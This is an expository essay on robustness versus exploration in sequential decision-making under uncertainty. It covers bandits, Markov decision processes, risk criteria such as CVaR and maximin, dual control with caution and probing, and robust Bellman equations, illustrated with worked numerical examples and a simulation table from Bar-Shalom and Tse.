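# Robustness and exploration in sequential decisions when the environment is uncertain

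## The decision problem and the standards for judging a policy

In sequential decision-making under uncertainty, an agent acts repeatedly in an environment it does not fully know. Each action brings an immediate reward or loss and may also give the agent information that improves its later actions. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) uses the example of a doctor treating a series of patients. The doctor sees only the outcomes of the treatments she prescribes, so her choices determine what she can learn.

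An agent that is uncertain about its environment can respond in two ways. It can adopt a robust policy, which performs tolerably even in the worst environments consistent with the evidence, or it can explore, choosing some actions partly for what their outcomes will reveal. Control engineers call exploration "probing", and they use "caution" to mean choosing a milder or better-known action because the effects of the alternatives are uncertain. Probing and caution often conflict, because an untried action is both the most informative one available and the one whose safety is hardest to guarantee.

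### Ignorance and chance

Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the environment, and more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance and remains even for an agent that knows the environment completely. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) illustrates the difference with a coin of unknown bias. More flips reduce the uncertainty about the probability of heads, but each flip is still just as random.

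The difference also has a mathematical form. Let $G$ be the total reward an agent collects and $M$ the environment it is in. *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation* (2024) splits the variance of $G$ as follows:

$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = \mathrm{Var}_M\big(\mathbb{E}[G \mid M]\big) + \mathbb{E}_M\big(\mathrm{Var}[G \mid M]\big)$$

The epistemic part of the variance, $\mathrm{Var}_M(\mathbb{E}[G \mid M])$, measures how much the average reward differs from one plausible environment to another. It goes to zero as data identify the true environment. The remaining term is the variance within each environment, averaged over environments, and it need not shrink. The epistemic part shrinks only if the data are informative about the actions being evaluated, and an agent that never tries an action gathers no direct evidence about it.

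Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, called an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by collecting data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise. They also noted that epistemic uncertainty can make random events dependent on one another. Flips of a coin do not influence each other, yet if nobody knows the coin's bias, a run of heads makes heads more probable on the next flip. Learning relies on this dependence. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) objects that machine-learning researchers have conflated several distinct quantities under the two labels, and it starts instead from a decision and its loss. For sequential decisions the rough division is mostly enough, because the practical issue is whether an observation made now could improve a later choice.

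### Policies, bandits and Markov decision processes

A policy is a rule that takes what the agent has observed so far and gives its next action, or probabilities over actions. A stationary policy uses only the current situation, so it treats the same situation the same way every time. A history-dependent policy can use the whole record, so it can act differently after an unexpected observation.

The horizon is the number of decisions that remain, during which anything learned can still be of use. Where a problem has no fixed end, theorists usually discount the future instead. A reward $r_t$ that arrives $t$ rounds from now counts for $\gamma^t r_t$, with a discount factor $\gamma$ of at least 0 and less than 1, and the agent maximises

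$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

The weights $\gamma^t$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the total weight on all rewards equals that of ten undiscounted rounds when the discount factor is 0.9 and a hundred when it is 0.99.

The simplest problem in which exploration matters is the multi-armed bandit. The agent has a fixed list of options, or arms, with unknown payoffs. In each round it picks one arm and sees only that arm's payoff. *Bandits roaming Hilbert space* (2025) traces the name to old slot machines, which people called one-armed bandits because they took a player's money at the pull of a lever. A formal description needs a set of actions, a set of environments the agent might be in, and the number of rounds $T$.

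In a Markov decision process (MDP), unlike in a bandit, the agent's actions change the state of the world, such as a patient's health or the stock in a warehouse. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each transition and a table of transition probabilities $P(s, a, s')$, which give the chance of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A bandit is an MDP with a single state. Choosing actions is harder in an MDP with many states because, as Grand-Clément (2026) explains in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, an action with a good immediate reward may lead to a state with no good rewards within reach. Exploratory actions can also lead to such states.

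### A two-option example

A bandit problem with two options illustrates the conflict between probing and caution. An agent chooses between them in each of $T$ rounds. The known option gives a reward of 5 each round. The untried option gives either 9 every round, with probability $p$, or 2 every round, and one trial reveals which.

The example contains no chance in the sense above, because every payoff is certain within each of the two possible environments. A single trial removes all the epistemic uncertainty. A policy must specify whether and in which round to try the unknown option, and what to do after each result. Information from the trial is useful only in later rounds. The value of information is the gain that an observation brings to later decisions. Real problems are harder because one trial rarely resolves the uncertainty, and a bad trial may do far more harm than a poor payoff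 in one round.

### Two ways to represent ignorance

A probability distribution over environments can represent what the agent does not know. The agent starts with a prior distribution and revises it by Bayes' rule as data arrive, which gives the posterior. In the two-option example, the posterior is the number $p$, which jumps to 1 or 0 after a trial. An MDP has many more unknowns. Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, give every state-action pair its own Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities, and update its parameters with the transitions observed from that pair. With a weak prior, a pair that the agent has rarely visited keeps a wide posterior, however much the agent has learned about other pairs.

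The other way is to list the plausible models without weighting them. An agent may have no basis for choosing a particular $p$, a condition that economists call ambiguity. It can then use an ambiguity set, which contains every model it is not prepared to rule out. The members may be environments, here the one that pays 9 and the one that pays 2, or probability distributions, such as every $p$ between 0.2 and 0.6. Philosophers call a set of distributions a credal set, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares it to a committee in which each member holds one definite probabilistic opinion. If $p$ may be anything from 0 to 1, worst-case reasoning over distributions gives the same result as worst-case reasoning over environments, because the least favourable $p$ for any policy puts all its weight on one environment.

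Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, unify the two representations. They treat the environment as a random draw, which makes a policy's value random, and then apply a risk measure, a rule for reducing a random quantity to one number. Averaging gives one standard for judging policies, and taking the lowest value among all the environments the distribution allows gives another. They also distinguish static environments, which are drawn once and then stay fixed, as in the two-option example, from resampled ones, which are drawn again each round. Learning helps only in the static case, because when the environment is redrawn independently every round from a distribution the agent already knows, past results carry no information about future ones.

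### Standards for judging a policy

Let $V(\pi, M)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $M$. It averages over chance, so the only remaining uncertainty is epistemic, about which environment the agent is in. Benyamine and colleagues contrast this approach with risk-averse planning, in which the agent knows the environment and hedges against bad luck.

The most familiar standard is expected value, the average over the posterior:

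$$\mathbb{E}_M\big[V(\pi, M)\big]$$

Judging a policy by its average performance across the plausible environments allows a large gain in one environment to make up for a large loss in another.

The worst-case or maximin standard ranks policies by their value in the least favourable member of an ambiguity set $\mathcal{M}$, and the agent solves

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{M \in \mathcal{M}} V(\pi, M)$$

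The maximin standard protects a minimum reward that the agent gets whichever environment in the set is the true one. Grand-Clément presents the problem as a game in which the agent commits to a policy and an adversary, Nature, then picks the environment. The agent's policy may react to what it observes, while Nature's choice is fixed. In one of his examples, one of two actions always leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, and the agent does not know which is which. The best stationary policy is to choose between them with a fair coin every time. The agent gets a strictly better guarantee by tossing the coin once, observing which state it reaches, and taking the good action from then on. At a discount factor of 0.9, his formulas give about 4.29 for the policy that learns and 2.37 for the stationary one. So the maximin standard does not prevent an agent from using information. In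 this example, though, the agent gives up no reward to get the information, because the two actions look equally good before the first toss.

Between the average and the floor lie standards that use the posterior but concentrate on part of it. The $\alpha$-quantile of a policy's value is

$$q_\alpha(\pi) = \inf\{z : \Pr(V(\pi, M) \le z) \ge \alpha\}$$

A low risk level $\alpha$ makes the criterion focus on the bad end of the posterior, and a high one on the good end. With $\alpha$ at 0.05, the criterion protects the agent in all but the worst 5 per cent of cases under the posterior. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, studied criteria of this type as a trade-off between optimistic and pessimistic views of an estimated model.

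Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the posterior:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi) = \frac{1}{\alpha} \int_0^\alpha q_u(\pi)\, du$$

It protects against the depth of the bad cases as well as their frequency. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, stated both measures for financial losses, where the quantile goes by the name value at risk. They preferred CVaR for practical reasons. Value at risk can rate a combination of two portfolios as riskier than the two portfolios' separate risks added together, and it can have many local optima, which makes it hard to minimise. They showed that an optimiser can find CVaR without first computing the quantile. In terms of rewards, their formula becomes

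$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi) = \max_c \Big\{ c - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(c - V(\pi, M),\, 0)\big] \Big\}$$

These standards can give very different values for the same policy. Suppose ten environments are equally likely and a policy earns 1 in the worst, 2 in the next, and so on up to 10. Its expected value is 5.5 and its worst-case value is 1. At a risk level of 0.2, its quantile is 2 and its CVaR is 1.5. If the policy instead lost 100 in the worst environment, the quantile would still be 2, but the CVaR would drop to −49.

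Regret measures a policy against a benchmark, usually the best that an agent could have done had it known the environment from the start. Write $V^*(M)$ for that best value. *A Behavioral Model for Exploration vs. Exploitation* (2022) gives the usual definition for bandits, in which worst-case regret is the largest shortfall over all the environments:

$$\max_{M \in \mathcal{M}} \big[V^*(M) - V(\pi, M)\big]$$

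Minimizing worst-case regret protects the agent against missing a large opportunity. Suppose a policy earns 30 in an environment where 50 was possible, and 10 in an environment where 12 was possible. Its worst-case regret is 20, from the first environment, while its worst-case value is 10, from the second, where it could have earned only 2 more. Averaging regret over a prior, which Foster and Rakhlin call the Bayesian viewpoint, ranks policies the same way as expected value, because the average of the best achievable value $V^*(M)$ does not depend on the policy.

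Some standards do not fit dynamic programming, the usual way to compute a policy, in which the value of a state equals the reward now plus the discounted value of the next state. Benyamine and colleagues studied risk measures that depend only on the distribution of values and never prefer a lower value to a higher one. They proved that, for static environments, only the worst case and the best case among these measures fit the recursion across a broad class of problems. Expected value does not fit it, as their example shows. A process pays 1 each round while it lasts and continues with a fixed but unknown probability, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With a discount factor of one half, its expected value is $2 \ln 2$, or about 1.39, but one step of the recursion turns that number into about 1.35. The values differ because a process that has lasted another round is more likely to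 have a high chance of continuing, and a recursion over states alone ignores that evidence.

There are two common remedies. In Bayes-adaptive planning the posterior becomes part of the state, so the recursion carries the evidence along, at the price of a much larger problem. Song and colleagues instead apply the quantile anew at each step, to the expected value of the next state, and their agent picks the action that maximises

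$$r(s, a) + \gamma\, q_\alpha\big(\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P}[V(s')]\big)$$

where the quantile runs over the posterior for the transition probabilities $P$. The result is easy to compute, but it is generally not the $\alpha$-quantile of the total reward.

### Optimism, pessimism and the puzzle

Optimism means judging each action by the upper end of the values consistent with the data. Pessimism means judging it by the lower end.

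Much of the classical theory of learning recommends optimism, and Foster and Rakhlin give a simple case that shows why. One option always pays 1/2. Another pays 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise nothing. An agent tries each once and from then on picks whichever has the higher average so far. With probability 1/4 the better option pays nothing on its only trial, and the agent never returns to it, losing an average of 1/4 in every round that follows. The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, avoids this trap by adding a bonus to each option's average. For rewards between 0 and 1, the agent picks the option $a$ with the highest

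$$\hat{f}(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2 \log(2T^2A/\delta)}{n(a)}}$$

where $\hat{f}(a)$ is the average payoff so far, $n(a)$ the number of times the agent has tried the option, $A$ the number of options and $\delta$ the probability of error the agent will accept. The bonus is largest for the options with the fewest trials. With this rule regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{AT}$, so the loss per round fades as the rounds go by, and no rule can do better in the worst case except by a logarithmic factor. Optimism is thus very nearly the best an agent can do by worst-case regret, which is itself a demanding and rather cautious standard.

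In theories of learning, knowing little about an untried option is a reason to try it, whereas in theories of caution it is a reason to leave the option alone. Treetanthiploet (2019) wrote in the summary of an Oxford seminar that people making robust decisions optimise for the worst case when they do not know the probabilities, while most theories of reinforcement learning encourage optimism so that learning takes place. Li (2019), in *The K-armed bandit problem with multiple priors*, found that the more ambiguous an option is, the less incentive an ambiguity-averse agent has to experiment with it.

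## What probing is worth and what caution takes away

An agent that maximises expected value needs no separate rule for when to explore if its plans account for what it will know later as well as what it knows now. Choosing the plan with the highest expected value also determines how much exploration is worthwhile.

### Belief as part of the state

Consider an agent in a Markov decision process that does not know the transition probabilities. It holds a belief $b$, which is its current posterior over environments. In Bayes-adaptive planning, the state of the enlarged problem is the pair $(s, b)$. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the Bellman equation for the larger problem, which is the recursion that the value of the best plan satisfies:

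$$V^*(s,b) = \max_a \Big( R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,b,a)\, V^*(s', b') \Big)$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, and $P(s' \mid s,b,a)$ is the probability of moving to $s'$, averaged over the environments in the belief $b$. The agent gets the new belief $b'$ by applying Bayes' rule after it sees the move from $s$ to $s'$.

Information enters the plan through the updated belief $b'$. An action with a poor immediate reward can still be best if the resulting beliefs allow better choices later. If $b$ replaced $b'$ on the right-hand side, the agent would plan as though it would never learn anything.

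The more an agent already knows about an action, the less taking it once can change the agent's belief. Suppose an action leads to one of two states and the agent's belief about it is a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters work like counts of past transitions. If each state has one count, the estimated probability of each is 1/2, and a single new transition raises the observed state's estimate to 2/3. If each has 50 counts, the same transition raises it only to 51/101, or about 0.505.

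The agent knows the dynamics of the enlarged problem, though not those of the original. In principle, it can solve the enlarged problem like any other and take the action with the highest value, as *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) explains. The equation contains no reward for knowledge itself. According to *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023), optimal exploration reduces uncertainty only where doing so raises expected future returns, and it ignores irrelevant parts of the environment. The resulting policy generally earns less than the best policy for the true environment because, as the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes, it may need extra actions to gather information. It is also optimal only relative to the prior. If the prior gives a good environment too little probability, the agent will undervalue the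 action that would reveal it.

### The two-option example under expected value

In the two-option example the physical state never changes, so the belief $p$ is the whole state. Choosing the known option leaves $p$ as it was, and after a trial the agent either collects 9 in every round or goes back to 5. With $n$ rounds left, the Bellman equation is

$$V_n(p) = \max\big\{\, 5 + V_{n-1}(p),\;\; p \cdot 9n + (1-p)\,[\,2 + 5(n-1)\,] \,\big\}$$

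with $V_0 = 0$. Compared with never trying the unknown option, a trial with $n$ rounds left gains $4n$ if the option is good and loses 3 if it is bad, so the expected gain is $4pn - 3(1-p)$. The gain grows with $n$, which means that the agent should make the trial in the first round or never. With $T$ rounds in total, the trial is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{3}{4T+3}$$

The threshold is 0.43 for one round, 0.07 for ten rounds and 0.007 for a hundred. An agent with a hundred rounds left should therefore try an option even if it believes there is a 99 per cent chance that the option is bad. Discounting with no fixed end has the same effect as a fixed horizon with the same total weight, so a discount factor of 0.9 also gives 0.07, and a factor of 0.99 gives 0.007.

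With $p = 0.2$ and $T = 10$, the trial yields 3.4 on average in its own round, 1.6 less than the known option. Knowing the answer then adds 4 with probability 0.2 in each of the nine remaining rounds, for a total expected gain of 7.2. The trial therefore raises the expected total from 50 to 55.6, although an agent that considered only the current round would refuse it.

The value of information also depends on how undecided the agent is. When $p$ is below 3/7, an agent without the answer would stay with the known option, and the answer is worth $4p$ per later round. When $p$ is above 3/7, the agent would choose the unknown option anyway, so the answer helps only if that option is bad, and it is worth $3(1-p)$ per later round. The value peaks at about 1.71 per round when $p = 3/7$ and falls to zero at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$.

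### Controls that also inform

Control theorists studied the same problem before the Bayes-adaptive formulation was named. In four papers published in 1960 and 1961, A. A. Feldbaum wrote that a controller of an uncertain process must both direct the process towards its target and investigate it so that later control improves. He called this dual control. A control action has a dual effect if it changes both the process and how accurately the controller can later estimate it.

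Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, examined about the simplest model in which a dual effect occurs. The controller chooses an input $u$ and observes $y = gu + e$, where $e$ is random noise with variance 1 and $g$ is an unknown gain, the strength with which the input acts on the output. If the controller's belief about $g$ is a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, its variance after the observation is

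$$\sigma^2_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma^2}{1 + \sigma^2 u^2}$$

If the variance starts at 1, an input of 1 reduces it to 0.5 and an input of 3 reduces it to 0.1. An input of zero leaves it at 1, because the output is then only noise.

Whether reducing the variance is worthwhile depends on how the expected future cost, $J(\hat g, \sigma^2)$, varies with the current estimate $\hat g$ and its variance. An observation that lowers the variance by $\eta$ also moves the estimate by a random amount with variance $\eta$. Suppose that $J = \hat g^2 + k\sigma^2$ for some $k$. Moving the estimate adds $\eta$ to the expected future cost, and lowering the variance subtracts $k\eta$, so learning lowers the cost if $k$ is greater than 1 and makes no difference if $k = 1$. Wang and colleagues prove that, for suitably smooth cost functions, information is neutral exactly when the future cost equals the average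 of what it would be if the controller knew $g$, so that learning more about $g$ could not reduce it. If $k$ is below 1, information raises the expected cost. This can happen when a planner uses an approximate cost function, but not with the true optimal one, because free evidence never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximises it.

Some systems have no dual effect, meaning that the controller's actions change the state but not how much the controller learns about it. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026) gives a small example in which a controller can leave an object near 0 or move it to about 2, and then measures its position. Before the measurement, the variance of the position is 2 either way. If the sensor's noise variance is always 1, the measurement reduces the variance of the position to 0.67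 whichever action the controller takes. If the noise variance is instead 1 plus the square of the position, the measurement reduces the variance to 0.67 near 0 but only to 1.43 near 2, so the action affects how much the controller learns.

Probing gains nothing without a dual effect. The best-known case is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem, in which the controller knows the coefficients of a linear system, the noise is normal and the cost is quadratic. Tse (1974), in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, explains that the controls here cannot change future estimation errors. The optimal rule is certainty equivalence, which means acting as though the current estimate were the truth. If the system's gain is unknown, the controls do change those errors, and certainty equivalence is generally no longer optimal. It can still be optimal in some problems with a dual effect. Wang and colleagues recount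 that a 1974 theorem appeared to rule this out, until Derpich and Yüksel found an error in the proof and gave a counterexample.

### Three parts of the expected cost

Caution already appears when only one decision remains. Suppose that the next state is $ax + gu + c$ plus noise, that the target is zero, and that the cost is the square of the next state plus $r$ times the square of the control. The best control is then

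$$u = -\frac{\hat g\,(ax + c)}{\hat g^2 + \sigma^2 + r}$$

Certainty equivalence gives the same formula without $\sigma^2$. With $x = 0$, $c = 3.5$, $r = 1$ and an estimated gain of −0.5, it gives a control of 1.4. With a variance of $\sigma^2 = 0.5$, the best control is 1.0. It is smaller because the error from a wrong gain estimate grows with the size of the control. Economists associate this argument with William Brainard. *Policymaking under uncertainty* reviews his 1967 model as the original case for gradual policy.

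With more than one decision left, a larger control also produces better estimates, and the two effects pull in opposite directions. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, separated them by approximation. They took the path that the system would follow without any noise or estimation error and expanded the future cost around it, keeping terms up to second order. The expected cost of a control $u$ then splits into

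$$J(u) = J_D(u) + J_C(u) + J_P(u)$$

The deterministic part $J_D$ contains the cost of the control and the future cost along the noise-free path. Minimizing it alone leads to certainty equivalence.

The caution part $J_C$ contains the uncertainty about the next state and future random disturbances, weighted by the cost they cause. The controller cannot remove this uncertainty, but its choice of control affects how much the uncertainty adds to the cost. In Bar-Shalom and Tse's example, $J_C$ rises steadily with the control, because multiplying a large control by a poorly known gain makes the next state very uncertain.

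The probing part $J_P$ contains the uncertainty that will remain after each future observation, when the controller makes its later decisions:

$$J_P(u) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_j \mathrm{tr}\big[\,W_j\, \Sigma_j(u)\,\big]$$

Here $\Sigma_j(u)$ is the covariance matrix of the estimation errors at step $j$, and $W_j$ weights those errors by how much they harm performance. The trace, tr, sums the weighted terms. Bar-Shalom and Tse interpret the weights as approximate values of future information. In their example, $J_P$ falls as the control grows because a larger control makes the gain easier to estimate.

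Whether caution or probing dominates depends on the problem. Bar-Shalom (1981), in *Stochastic dynamic programming*, classified control problems by whether uncertainty makes the best control milder or more aggressive, and used this to identify problems where a sophisticated rule should improve control substantially.

### A two-period experiment

Bar-Shalom and Tse simulated a system with two decisions to see how well different rules handle the conflict. The state starts at zero and follows $x(k+1) = ax(k) + gu(k) + c$ plus noise. The controller observes the state exactly, and $g$ is the only unknown parameter. The loss penalizes the squared distance of the state from zero and the squared controls.

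The five rules they compared were certainty equivalence, an open-loop feedback rule that allows for present uncertainty but plans as though no more observations would arrive, two adaptive rules by Elizabeth MacRae and Gregory Chow, and their own rule based on the three-part cost. They also searched for the first control with the lowest simulated cost and used it as the optimum. Each run drew a true gain from the prior, applied the first control, updated the estimate and then applied the best possible second control given the updated estimate. The rules therefore differed only in their first control.

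The table gives the average cost over 10,000 runs for each rule in each of the seven cases.

| Case | Certainty equivalence | Open-loop feedback | MacRae | Chow | Three-part rule | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 18.158 | 17.239 | 17.246 | 17.396 | 17.350 | 17.230 |
| II | 17.178 | 12.533 | 12.530 | 13.100 | 12.652 | 12.497 |
| III | 18.474 | 14.554 | 14.633 | 14.550 | 15.070 | 14.538 |
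| IV | 24.10 | 24.10 | 24.10 | 24.10 | 18.70 | 17.60 |
| V | 2.114 | 1.889 | 1.888 | 1.921 | 1.933 | 1.881 |
| VI | 1.563 | 1.414 | 1.411 | 1.467 | 1.422 | 1.411 |
| VII | 0.656 | 0.633 | 0.680 | 0.659 | 0.681 | 0.605 |

In Case I, caution dominates. The estimated gain is −0.5 with a variance of 0.5, so there is about a one in four chance that the control pushes the state in the wrong direction. Certainty equivalence applies a first control of 2.53, while the optimum is 1.63. The three-part rule is more cautious than the optimum and applies only 1.33, because the caution part of its cost rises much more steeply than the probing part falls.

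Case IV has the same variance but an estimated gain of exactly zero. A certainty-equivalent controller treats that estimate as the true gain, which would make any control ineffective, so it applies none. The open-loop rule also applies none, because under that rule a control adds cost and uncertainty with no expected benefit. Without a control, the observation provides no information about the gain, so the estimate stays at zero and the second control is zero too. The MacRae and Chow rules were meant to account for learning, but they also applied zero control. Only the three-part rule probed. Its control of 2.40 was larger than the optimal 1.67, but its cost of 18.70 was far below the 24.10 of the other rules.

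Despite its extra computation, the three-part rule had a higher average cost than the open-loop rule in the six cases other than Case IV, and in Case VII it also had a higher average cost than certainty equivalence. Many of the differences are small compared with the statistical error of each average, which was about 0.09 in Case I. However, Bar-Shalom and Tse used the same random numbers for every rule, so the comparisons are more reliable than that error suggests.

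They gave two explanations for the success of simple rules. The first was the short horizon, because with two periods only one later decision can benefit from what the controller learns. The horizon also matters in the two-option example, where the threshold for a trial is 0.27 with two rounds and 0.07 with ten. The second explanation was accidental learning, which is what a controller learns from actions it takes for other reasons. In Case I, the certainty-equivalent control of 2.53 cuts the variance of the gain from 0.5 to about 0.03, and the milder optimal control cuts it to about 0.07. Deliberate probing can add little when ordinary control is this informative.

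Bar-Shalom and Tse concluded that caution dominates probing in every case but IV, but their optimum for Case VII suggests that probing dominates there too. In Case VII the objective doesn't penalize the first state's distance from zero, so the controller can experiment in the first period with little penalty. The optimal first control is 0.85, well above the 0.34 that certainty equivalence gives. Case IV is extreme because the estimate is exactly zero. With any other estimate, even a certainty-equivalent controller would have applied some control and learned a little.

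### More periods and more unknowns

Economists have computed optimal policies for longer problems by treating a policymaker as the controller of an uncertain economy. Edward Prescott (1972) considered a single unknown slope and horizons of up to six periods. He found that the optimal policy differed little from a myopic one, which minimises only the current period's expected loss, except when the slope was very uncertain.

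In *Learning by Doing and the Value of Optimal Experimentation*, Wieland added a second unknown and reached the opposite result. His agent chooses $x$ and observes $y = \alpha + \beta x$ plus noise, without knowing $\alpha$ or $\beta$. If only the slope $\beta$ were unknown, any sizeable $x$ would be informative. With both unknown, an agent that keeps choosing nearly the same $x$ learns the average $y$ at that point, but many pairs of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fit that average equally well. An agent that does not experiment can therefore settle on an action that seems best under a wrong belief and never produces evidence against it. Wieland found that substantial experimentation was optimal over a wide range of beliefs, and that it greatly sped up learning and improved later payoffs.

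Morozov (2011), in *Learning and Active Control of Stationary Autoregression with Unknown Slope and Persistence*, studied an economy in which the policymaker knows neither the effect of its policy nor how long past disturbances persist. Raising the discount factor slightly increased experimentation everywhere, as the two-option example would suggest. Larger random shocks mostly made the optimal policy more cautious. Greater uncertainty about persistence led to more experimentation at first, but to less once it was great enough to put even the sign of the effect in doubt. More uncertainty therefore does not always justify more probing, even for an agent that maximises expected value.

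In *Benefits from U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation*, Cogley, Colacito and Sargent (2005) isolated the benefit of deliberate experimentation for a policymaker who is unsure whether higher inflation can lower unemployment. They solved two Bellman equations, one in which the policymaker learns and experiments and one in which the policymaker only learns. A comparison with a policymaker who learns nothing would overstate the benefit of experimentation, because a policymaker who does not experiment may still learn.

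### Why exact solutions are rare

Tse gave three reasons why dynamic programming rarely yields a usable dual controller. Describing the belief may take infinitely many numbers, or a list that grows with time. The optimal future cost usually has no formula, so the planner must tabulate it. The table of controls for every possible belief at every step is too large to store.

The difficulty appears even in small problems. Wang and colleagues' model has one unknown, and two numbers fully describe the belief about it, yet the Bellman equation generally has no closed-form solution. Describing the belief in Wieland's model takes five numbers, and Morozov's problem requires a six-dimensional grid, which would have 64 million points at 20 points per dimension. In a Markov decision process with ten states and four actions, the agent must keep 400 transition counts, and planning only ten steps ahead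 involves about $10^{16}$ possible sequences of actions and outcomes.

The total cost of a control can have two low points, one at a mild control and one at a control large enough to be informative. A slight change in belief can then move the optimum from one to the other. Morozov found such jumps in the optimal policy. They rule out many of the faster numerical methods because those methods assume that policies change smoothly.

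Practical planners therefore use approximations. Bar-Shalom and Tse kept only the mean and covariance of the belief, and their method could run a 20-period problem with six unknown parameters in about 45 seconds on a computer of the time. Alpcan and Shames, in *An Information-Based Learning Approach to Dual Control*, plan a few steps ahead and add an objective for gaining knowledge, such as the expected reduction in entropy (a measure of uncertainty). This makes a controller probe without solving the full recursion, but it rewards information whether or not a later decision can use it. In the last round of the two-option example, a trial reduces entropy as much as in the first round, but the result has no value because no decisions remain.

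### Dual control with aversion to risk

Everything so far has used expected value. *Risk-Sensitive Dual Control* (Dey and Moore, 1997) replaces expected cost with the expected exponential of cost, $\mathbb{E}[\exp(\lambda C)]$, where $C$ is the total cost and $\lambda$ is a positive number. The exponential gives extra weight to very bad outcomes. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the criterion reduces to expected cost, and it is also closely linked to worst-case control. The recursion for the best plan multiplies the future value by the exponential of the immediate cost, whereas the ordinary Bellman equation adds the immediate cost to the future value. The control still influences the next belief, so there is still a reason to probe.

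An exponential criterion makes planning considerably simpler than a general risk-averse criterion does. Under a general criterion, the agent's attitude to the next gamble may depend on how much it has already lost. *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Bäuerle and Rieder, 2015) shows that the planner must then track a joint distribution over the hidden state and the accumulated cost. With an exponential criterion, a cost already incurred multiplies the value of every option by the same factor, because the exponential of a sum is a product.

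Dey and Moore found the optimal risk-sensitive controller as hard to compute as the ordinary one, and they tested an approximate version on a system whose gain changes over time. In one test, the random changes in the gain had four times the variance the controllers were designed for. In the other, the changes were correlated over time, although the controllers were designed for independent changes. The risk-sensitive controller had a lower cost than its ordinary counterpart in both tests. These tests measured protection against a wrong model of the noise and did not isolate the effect of probing. Dey and Moore had no general rule for choosing $\lambda$.

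The effect of such a criterion on probing is easy to calculate in the two-option example. Let the agent minimise $\mathbb{E}[\exp(-\lambda G)]$, where $G$ is its total reward. A trial in the first round is then worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{e^{3\lambda} - 1}{e^{3\lambda} - e^{-4\lambda T}}$$

As $\lambda$ approaches zero, this becomes the earlier threshold, $3/(4T+3)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the threshold is 0.51 for one round and 0.26 for both ten and a hundred. The loss of 3 from a bad trial keeps its full weight at any horizon, while each further round of gains adds less to the exponential criterion, so a longer horizon cannot lower the threshold below $1 - e^{-3\lambda}$. This limit is 0.95 when $\lambda = 1$ and approaches 1 as $\lambda$ grows. For any given $p$ below 1, a sufficiently risk-averse agent will therefore refuse the trial, however many rounds remain.

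## Why worst-case planning does not explore

In the two-option example, letting $\lambda$ grow without limit leads to worst-case planning, which needs no probabilities for the environments. The usual model is the robust Markov decision process, which applies the maximin standard to an ambiguity set $\mathcal{P}$ of transition probabilities.

### The robust Bellman equation

The ambiguity set usually comes from data. Grand-Clément describes a planner who estimates the transition probabilities from past transitions, then includes in the set every table of probabilities whose entries are within some margin of the estimates. The planner can use a wider margin where there are fewer observations.

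To make the problem solvable, most planners assume that Nature can choose the transition probabilities separately for each state and action. The ambiguity set is then a product of smaller sets,

$$\mathcal{P} = \prod_{(s,a)} \mathcal{P}_{sa}$$

where $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$ contains the allowed distributions over next states after action $a$ in state $s$. This property is called rectangularity, because a rectangle is likewise a product of two intervals, in which any allowed width can go with any allowed height. With a rectangular set, the highest guaranteed value $v(s)$ from each state satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

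$$v(s) = \max_a \; \min_{P(s,a) \in \mathcal{P}_{sa}} \; \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s')\big]$$

A planner can solve it by starting with any guess for $v$ and repeatedly updating that guess. In each state, the planner finds the least favourable distribution over next states for each action, under the current guess. It then sets the state's new value to the best of these worst cases. Each pass over the states multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so with a discount factor of 0.9, 44 passes reduce it at least a hundredfold.

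The inner minimum penalises unfamiliar actions. Suppose an action leads either to a state worth 10 or to one worth 0, and the estimated chance of the better state is 0.6. With a margin of 0.1, the worst-case chance is 0.5 and the action is worth 5 before discounting. If the action has been tried less often and the margin is 0.4, it is worth only 2. The robust equation thus subtracts a penalty for having few observations, where the upper confidence bound rule would add a bonus. Between two actions with equally good records, the robust planner chooses the one with more trials.

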